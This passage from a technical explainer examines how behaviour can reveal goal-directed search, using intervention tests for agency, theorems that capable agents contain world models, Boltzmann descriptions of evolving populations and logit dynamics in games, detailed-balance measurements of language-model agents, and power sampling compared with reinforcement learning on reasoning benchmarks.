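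For the test to be reliable, the system must be able to find out about the change, for instance through repeated trials. Otherwise even a good planner would fail. We must also check that the system's response disappears when we cut off the effects of its actions. If a mouse still aimed left when its aim made no difference to where it ended up, it would be responding to the ice in some other way, not aiming left in order to reach the cheese.

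We can apply this test to a particle in a fixed energy field, a Metropolis program and a planner, each at B. Suppose we keep the utilities the same but add a conveyor that carries anything moving right from B directly to E.

The particle fails the test. The force on it is the same as before, so its tendency to move right is unchanged. It does respond if we reshape the field near B, but the new force on it would be just as strong if a wall blocked its way.

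The Metropolis program's result depends on how it evaluates a proposal. If it computes where the move would actually lead, it now gets a utility of 3 and always accepts, so its probability of moving right rises from 0.18 to 0.5 at β = 1. If it looks up C in a stored table, its behaviour stays the same until someone corrects the table. So the program can pass, but only for the immediate result of a move.

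A change further away lets an observer tell the program from the planner. Suppose we remove the conveyor and lower E's utility from 3 to −3, so that crossing the valley is no longer worthwhile. E is not next to B, so the Metropolis program moves from B as before, even if it knows about the change. The table shows the results for the neighbour-weighted walker and for two walkers with ten moves left at β = 1. One of these two plans again after the change, and the other follows a stored copy of the planner's original move probabilities.

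| Walker on B | Moves to C when E is worth 3 | Moves to C when E is worth −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour-weighted | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Stored copy of the plan | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Plans afresh | 0.91 | 0.03 |

After the change, a few dozen trials would be enough to tell the planner from the stored copy.

Kenton and colleagues treat the stored copy as they treat a thermostat. If we rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with its design process. They classify most trained AI systems the same way, because the training process adapts to consequences but the finished policy generally does not.

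Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly, but the proof assumes, among other things, that agents always choose the best available action. A Boltzmann chooser at finite β doesn't, so the proof doesn't cover it, although we can still look for a response. The result also depends on which variables we include in the model. MacDermott and colleagues object that someone has to label certain variables as the mechanisms behind others, and that with different labels the procedure can fail to find an agent in the same mouse. They prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer, but acknowledge that interventions may distinguish real goals from ones that merely happen to fit the behaviour.

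### Reaching many goals

An observer can also change the goal instead of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. An observer can extract that knowledge, called a world model, from the agent's choices alone.

The theorem has several conditions. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the current state, receives a goal as an input and doesn't choose at random. Goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, or alternatives between such sequences, and for each one the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best achievable probability. If P is the true probability that some action leads from one state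 to another, the observer can estimate it with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.75, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.065. Longer sequences give better estimates, even if the agent often fails.

The method is to offer the agent a choice of bets. Suppose the mouse on the ice uses its first action to bet either that it will slip at most k times in its next 100 attempts or that it will slip more than k times. If it slips a quarter of the time, a capable mouse will bet on more than k slips when k is below about 25, and on at most k when k is above that. An observer can infer the slip probability from the value of k at which the mouse switches, without looking inside the mouse.

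Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's conditions did not hold. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

A Boltzmann chooser breaks a different condition because it acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to random agents, provided that δ is below ½. The proof needs this limit because an agent that picks between two opposite bets by tossing a coin wins half the time, so it can satisfy δ = ½ without knowing anything. Cifuentes also covered agents that can't fully observe their state. In that proof, an optimal agent shows all its knowledge of the world in its first action. It then moves entirely at random,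 which is enough because there is no deadline and a random walk eventually makes all the attempts that the bet requires.

Simply reaching a state is therefore poor evidence of a world model. In the row, even an indifferent walker is certain to reach E eventually, so it perfectly achieves the goal "reach E at some point".

Neither theorem applies to an ordinary Boltzmann chain, which has one fixed utility function and takes no goals as input. Even if we gave the neighbour-weighted rule a new utility function for each goal, it would still evaluate only the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that agents concerned only with the immediate result of an action need no world model. Their choices can be optimal whatever the value of a given transition probability.

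Passing wouldn't prove that a system searches either. Richens and colleagues stress that their theorem shows the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and situation would meet the theorem's conditions, so an observer could extract a world model from it, even though looking up an action involves no comparison of plans.

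### Grading and separating

Maximum entropy goal-directedness scores behaviour, so it can distinguish a short-sighted walker from a far-sighted one, but it gives the same score to any two systems with the same choice probabilities. The comparison between agents and devices has the same limitation, because it also uses only the moves the observer has seen.

An observer can distinguish more cases by intervening. Changing where a move leads distinguishes the particle from a program that evaluates the results of its moves, and changing a distant state distinguishes a system that makes a new plan each time from one that follows stored values. Giving a system many different goals shows whether its choices contain information about how the world works.

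These interventions detect sensitivity to consequences, which is not quite the same as search. A planner that scores every ten-move path and one that solves for the long-run values without listing any paths would turn back from the valley with the same probabilities when E lost its value, and they would make the same bets. If search means generating candidates and comparing them, behaviour gives only indirect clues, such as how long each system takes to respond, so the observer has to look at the mechanism to settle the question.

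## Which real systems behave this way?

Molecules at a fixed temperature are the standard example of a Boltzmann chain. Researchers have found the same mathematics in evolving populations, games and language models, though the evidence is much better for some than for others. The state, the utility and the inverse temperature β stand for different things in each system.

| System | State | Utility | β |
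|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving population | The genotype its members share | Logarithm of fitness | Proportional to population size |
| Players in a game | Everyone's current strategy | The game's potential, if it has one | How strongly payoffs affect choices |
| Language model rewriting its output | The latest word or formula | Inferred from the moves | Not separable from the utility |
| Sampling from a language model | A whole text | Logarithm of the text's probability | An exponent the researcher sets |

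### Evolving populations

A new mutation starts in a single individual, whose descendants may eventually replace the rest of the population or die out. If mutations are so rare that each one takes over or disappears before the next arises, the whole population nearly always shares one genotype, so we can treat it as a single walker that moves from genotype to genotype. *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005) showed that the long-run probability of finding such a population at each genotype has a Boltzmann form.

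The Moran process, a simple model of reproduction, shows why. At each step one individual reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces an individual picked at random. In a population of N, a mutant with r times the fitness of the others takes over with probability

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ).

To get the probability of the reverse replacement, we put 1/r in place of r. Dividing the first probability by the second leaves r to the power N − 1. If mutations from x to y are as common as those from y to x, and f is fitness, then

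P(x → y) / P(y → x) = exp((N − 1) × (ln f(y) − ln f(x))).

This is the ratio that detailed balance requires for a Boltzmann distribution with utility ln f and β = N − 1. In other models of reproduction, β is a different multiple of the population size. For the Wright–Fisher process, in which each generation replaces the last all at once, *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* gives β as twice the effective population size, which adjusts for how much chance affects reproduction.

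Suppose N is 1,001 and a mutation raises fitness by 0.1%. It takes over the population with probability about 0.16%, and the reverse mutation does so with probability about 0.06%. The population therefore loses nearly all such improvements, whereas the Metropolis rule accepts every one. But the ratio between the two probabilities is 2.7, the same as under the Metropolis rule, and that ratio determines how the chain divides its time between the two genotypes in the long run. With N at 10,001, the same advantage would make the chain spend about 22,000 times as long at the fitter genotype as at the other.

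Mutation itself may favour some genotypes. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* includes this bias as an extra factor, which corresponds to the base distribution. The number of genetic sequences that produce a trait also matters. *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* accounts for this with an entropy term, so a trait that many sequences produce can be more probable than a slightly fitter one that few produce.

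Sella and Hirsh concluded that once a population has settled, harmful mutations take over as often as beneficial ones, which contradicted a basic tenet of the nearly neutral theory of molecular evolution. Continued beneficial changes are therefore not evidence that a population is still improving. A settled Metropolis walker likewise steps down as often as up.

The result has several conditions. *Biophysical Fitness Landscapes for Transcription Factor Binding Sites* assumes that recombination separates the stretch of DNA under study from the rest of the genome, so that it evolves independently. Mutation without selection must satisfy detailed balance, and fitnesses must stay the same for long enough for the population to settle. Mutations must also be rare, which *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* expresses as

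number of bases × mutation rate per base × effective population size ≪ 1.

This limits how high β can go. For a gene of 1,000 bases and a mutation rate of one in a billion per base per generation, the population must be well below a million. In a larger population, several mutations spread at the same time, so the population no longer occupies a single state.

*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* argues that β is proportional to population size only while the environment stays fixed, and treats the two as separate quantities. Within a fixed environment, though, the Boltzmann description of evolution is easier to test than most theories of choice. Biologists can estimate population size and fitness without looking at how often each genotype occurs, then compare the predicted distribution with the observed one.

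### Variation around an optimum

Boltzmann weights can also describe a biological system without any account of how it moves between states. In *Optimization principles, revisited*, the physicist William Bialek considers a population of organisms whose parameters, such as the strengths of connections between neurons, give some average performance. He assumes that the parameters are otherwise as variable as possible. They then follow a Boltzmann distribution, with performance as utility and β set to reproduce that average. *Optimization and variability can coexist* makes the same assumption.

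The main result is that very variable parameters can still give nearly optimal performance. Near the optimum, the average loss of performance is

K × Λ × exp(2S/K) / (4πe),

where K is the number of parameters and S is the entropy of their distribution. Λ is the geometric mean of the stiffnesses, which measure how sharply performance falls in each independent direction. (Bialek's printed formula leaves out the 2, but the equations before it imply it.)

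In one model network of 100 neurons, the stiffnesses that matter are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale over about five orders of magnitude. For the same entropy, a hundred directions with this spread would lose about 300 times less performance than a hundred that were all as stiff as the stiffest. If the pattern continues as K grows, Λ falls faster than K rises, and the loss shrinks towards zero. Having many parameters is not enough to produce this pattern. Bialek notes that it does not hold in a deep neural network trained to classify images with random labels.

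This supports a Boltzmann chain less strongly than the evolutionary result does, because the exponential comes from an assumption about variability, not a mechanism. Any process that allows harmless variation would also produce organisms with different parameters and similar performance.

### Players who revise one at a time

In 1993 the economist Lawrence Blume studied players who revise their strategies one at a time, at random moments. A revising player picks each strategy with probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), where the payoff is what the strategy would earn against everyone else's current choices. Economists call this process logit dynamics.

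Each player responds only to their own payoff, so the group may not tend to increase any shared function. It does if the game has a potential, a single function Φ of everyone's strategies that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches. The group then settles on a distribution proportional to exp(βΦ).

To check this, let x and y differ only in one player's strategy, and let u be that player's payoff. The probability of moving from x to y is exp(βu(y)) divided by a sum over all the strategies the player could pick. The sum is the same for the move back, because the player has the same options against the same opponents. Detailed balance therefore requires only that

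Φ(x) + u(y) = Φ(y) + u(x),

which follows from the definition of a potential. Under the neighbour-weighted rule, by contrast, the corresponding sum differs from state to state.

The potential does not necessarily measure what is good for the players. Suppose two firms each choose between an old technical standard and a new one. The old one earns a firm 3 whatever the other firm does. The new one earns a firm 4 if both adopt it and 0 if only one does.

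| State | Payoffs | Potential | Long-run probability at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both old | 3 and 3 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Both new | 4 and 4 | −2 | 0.11 |
| One of each | 3 and 0 | −3 | 0.08 |

Both firms would earn more with the new standard, but they spend most of their time on the old one, and the share of time they spend there approaches 1 as β rises. A firm that adopts the new standard alone loses 3, whereas a firm that abandons it alone loses only 1, so the firms leave the better arrangement more easily than the worse one.

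Some games, such as matching pennies, have no potential. One player wins 1 from the other if their coins show the same face, and loses 1 if they differ. The loser always gains by turning their coin over, so the players tend to go round the four arrangements in a loop. A potential would have to rise at every step of the loop, which is impossible because it must return to its starting value. At β = 1, each step forward has a probability of 0.44 and each step back 0.06. In the long run, all four arrangements are still equally common, as they would be at β = 0, so someone who saw only their shares might conclude that payoffs had no effect.

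The proof also fails if all players revise their strategies at once, because each then responds to strategies the others may be abandoning. Blume's result assumes that players make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them, and that they ignore how others will react, so how well the model fits real people depends on whether they behave this way.

### Language models that rewrite their own output

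Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, measured a system's moves directly. Their agents were programs that gave a language model the current state and used its answer as the next one. They looked for a potential V such that, for every pair of states,

ln(P(x → y) / P(y → x)) = β(V(x) − V(y)).

Low potential corresponds to high utility. The equation is a form of detailed balance, so V exists only if detailed balance holds.

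In one experiment, each state was a word whose letters add up to 100 when A counts as 1 and Z as 26. Song and colleagues gave a language model one such word and asked it for another, 20,000 times with each of three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 5 distinct valid words, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 13 and GPT-5 Nano produced 645.

Claude usually went to "ATTITUDE" and then got stuck, finding another valid word in only 62 of 3,542 recorded attempts from there. Gemini ended up alternating between "ATTITUDE" and "DISCIPLINE". Song and colleagues compare this to trapping at low temperature. But Claude's moves hardly test detailed balance. The words it both reached and left were linked only through "ATTITUDE", and we can always find a potential when the links form no loops. Claude also went from "TURKEY" to "ATTITUDE" 3,521 times and never went back, which fits detailed balance only if the potential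 of "TURKEY" is infinite.

GPT-5 Nano's moves between words formed loops. Detailed balance requires that, for any three words, the product of the transition probabilities around the loop is the same in both directions. Song and colleagues tested all 140 triplets for which they had data in every direction, and the two products agreed within sampling error.

In the other experiment, a state was a formula for fitting a set of measurements, and several language models proposed new formulas. The researchers recorded 50,228 transitions among 7,484 distinct formulas. They estimated V from these transitions and found a correlation of 0.92 between the two sides of the equation above.

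Some correlation would appear even without detailed balance, because V comes from the same data. Song and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis twice, once with randomised destinations and once with simulated moves that satisfied detailed balance by design.

| Task | Pairs of states | Measured correlation | Randomised | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting formulas | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
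| Words that add up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Random strings (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Random strings (GPT-5 Nano) | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |

In the random-string tasks, which served as controls, the model predicted the next number in a meaningless sequence, and a program used the answer to generate a new sequence. The results show that detailed balance isn't automatic when a language model chooses the next state. The other tasks come closer to detailed balance by very different amounts, and the task with words starting with S is not much closer than the controls.

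In the formula-fitting task, the researchers also found an explicit formula for the potential V, with 49 parameters. Of the 9,769 transitions with a probability above 5%, 69.56% lowered V, 25.83% raised it and 4.62% left it unchanged. Selecting probable transitions favours downward ones, because under detailed balance the more probable direction between two states is always the one that lowers V. A settled chain still makes both moves equally often, so the high share of downward transitions doesn't by itself show steady progress.

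A lower potential also doesn't mean a better answer. V comes entirely from the moves. Song and colleagues point out that the formulas the models favoured did not necessarily fit the measurements better. In the word task, every valid word is equally correct, so Claude does no better at the task by preferring "ATTITUDE".

Song and colleagues suggest that language models may generate text by implicitly learning potential functions rather than sets of rules and strategies. Their data are too weak to support this. A program that ignores the word it receives and draws the next one from a fixed list with fixed probabilities would satisfy detailed balance exactly, and its potential would reflect only how often each word comes up. A model with a stable set of favourite words could therefore pass the same tests. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they have not derived detailed balance from how models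 learn.

They do offer a way to change β. Suppose the agent generates M candidates and moves only if at least n of them agree, where n is more than half of M. When probabilities are small, this raises the ratio between forward and backward moves to roughly the nth power, which is equivalent to multiplying β by n. For example, if a move has a probability of 0.10 and its reverse 0.05, requiring three votes out of five changes their ratio from 2 to about 7.4. But the agent then makes the move in less than 1% of attempts, so raising β this way also makes it much slower.

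### Sampling in place of training

In the last case, researchers built the Boltzmann chain on purpose. A language model gives every text a probability p, the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or fragments of words), each given the ones before it. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) used a Metropolis procedure to sample texts in proportion to p^α, with α = 4. Since p^α = exp(α ln p), the target is a Boltzmann distribution with utility ln p and β = α.

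Researchers tested whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, mainly makes the model concentrate on answers it was already likely to give. If so, sampling from a sharpened version of the original model might work as well as this training.

Lowering the temperature, the usual method, sharpens the choice of each token separately, which is different from sharpening whole texts. Suppose a model can write only three texts. One starts with "a" and has probability 0.4, and the other two start with "b" and have probability 0.3 each. With α = 4, sharpening token by token gives "a" a probability of 0.16, because "b" is the more likely first token. Sharpening whole texts gives "a" a probability of 0.61, because it leads to the most likely text. The whole-text method therefore accounts for what can follow each token, much as the value-weighted rule does for states.

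Adding up the weights of all possible texts is impractical, so Karan and Du built each text in stages:

1. The model adds a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
3. The program accepts or rejects the new version by the Metropolis rule, with a correction because the model doesn't propose a rewrite and its reverse equally often.
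4. After ten such proposals, the model adds the next block.

The results for one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, were as follows.

| Benchmark | Original model | Low temperature | Metropolis sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

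Sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and science and beat it on programming, though the reinforcement learning had used only mathematics problems. But most of the improvement over the original model came from lowering the temperature, which takes almost no extra computation. Sampling's largest win, 73.2% to 13.4% on programming with Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, is also misleading, because reinforcement learning had lowered that model's score from 21.3%.

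On MATH500, the method generated about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. This multiplier grows in proportion to the length of the text, so it would be about 88 for an answer ten times as long. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reduces the extra tokens by rewriting mainly from points where the model is uncertain. *Power-SMC* (2026) instead develops many partial texts in parallel, and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

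Later work casts doubt on whether these methods reach the Boltzmann distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) reports that rewriting a block typically changes ln p by tens of units. At α = 4, the Metropolis rule then accepts almost any rewrite that raises the probability of the text and almost never accepts one that lowers it. The sampler therefore climbs greedily and stalls, even over 400 steps.

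A much simpler method develops 16 texts at once and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of only the four most probable. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for *Power-SMC* and 63.1% for low temperature alone. So most of the gain seems to come from selecting probable texts, whether or not the sampler settles.

Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the sharpened distribution more closely. For one model that already followed instructions well, this gave the best scores of any method. But the original Qwen2.5-7B gave answers that were far too short after this training, because a shorter text has fewer probabilities to multiply and so tends to have a higher p. The samplers had avoided this problem only because they never reached the sharpened distribution.

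Sampling also falls behind training on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that Karan and Du's method added 2.35 to 3.50 percentage points on MATH500 across three models. Their baseline already used a fairly low temperature, which probably explains part of the difference from the original results. The method gave no consistent gain on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On the 2024 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.58% with the method, 10.00% without it and 23.13% after reinforcement learning.

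Zhang and colleagues also had the original model generate the text, but used the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the original model's. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training on 120 AIME problems. Training therefore seems to change a small number of important token choices, which the sampler didn't find within its budget.

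Sharpening can make answers worse when we combine several texts by majority vote. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that it lowered scores in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 percentage points. For example, three texts with probability 0.2 each might reach the right answer while one with probability 0.3 reaches a wrong one. The right answer then has twice the probability of the wrong one, but sharpening with α = 4 gives the wrong one about 63% of the four texts' combined probability. The effect of a given α also varies widely between problems, because α multiplies differences in ln p. It barely changes the distribution if these differences are small, but puts nearly all the probability on a few texts if they are large.
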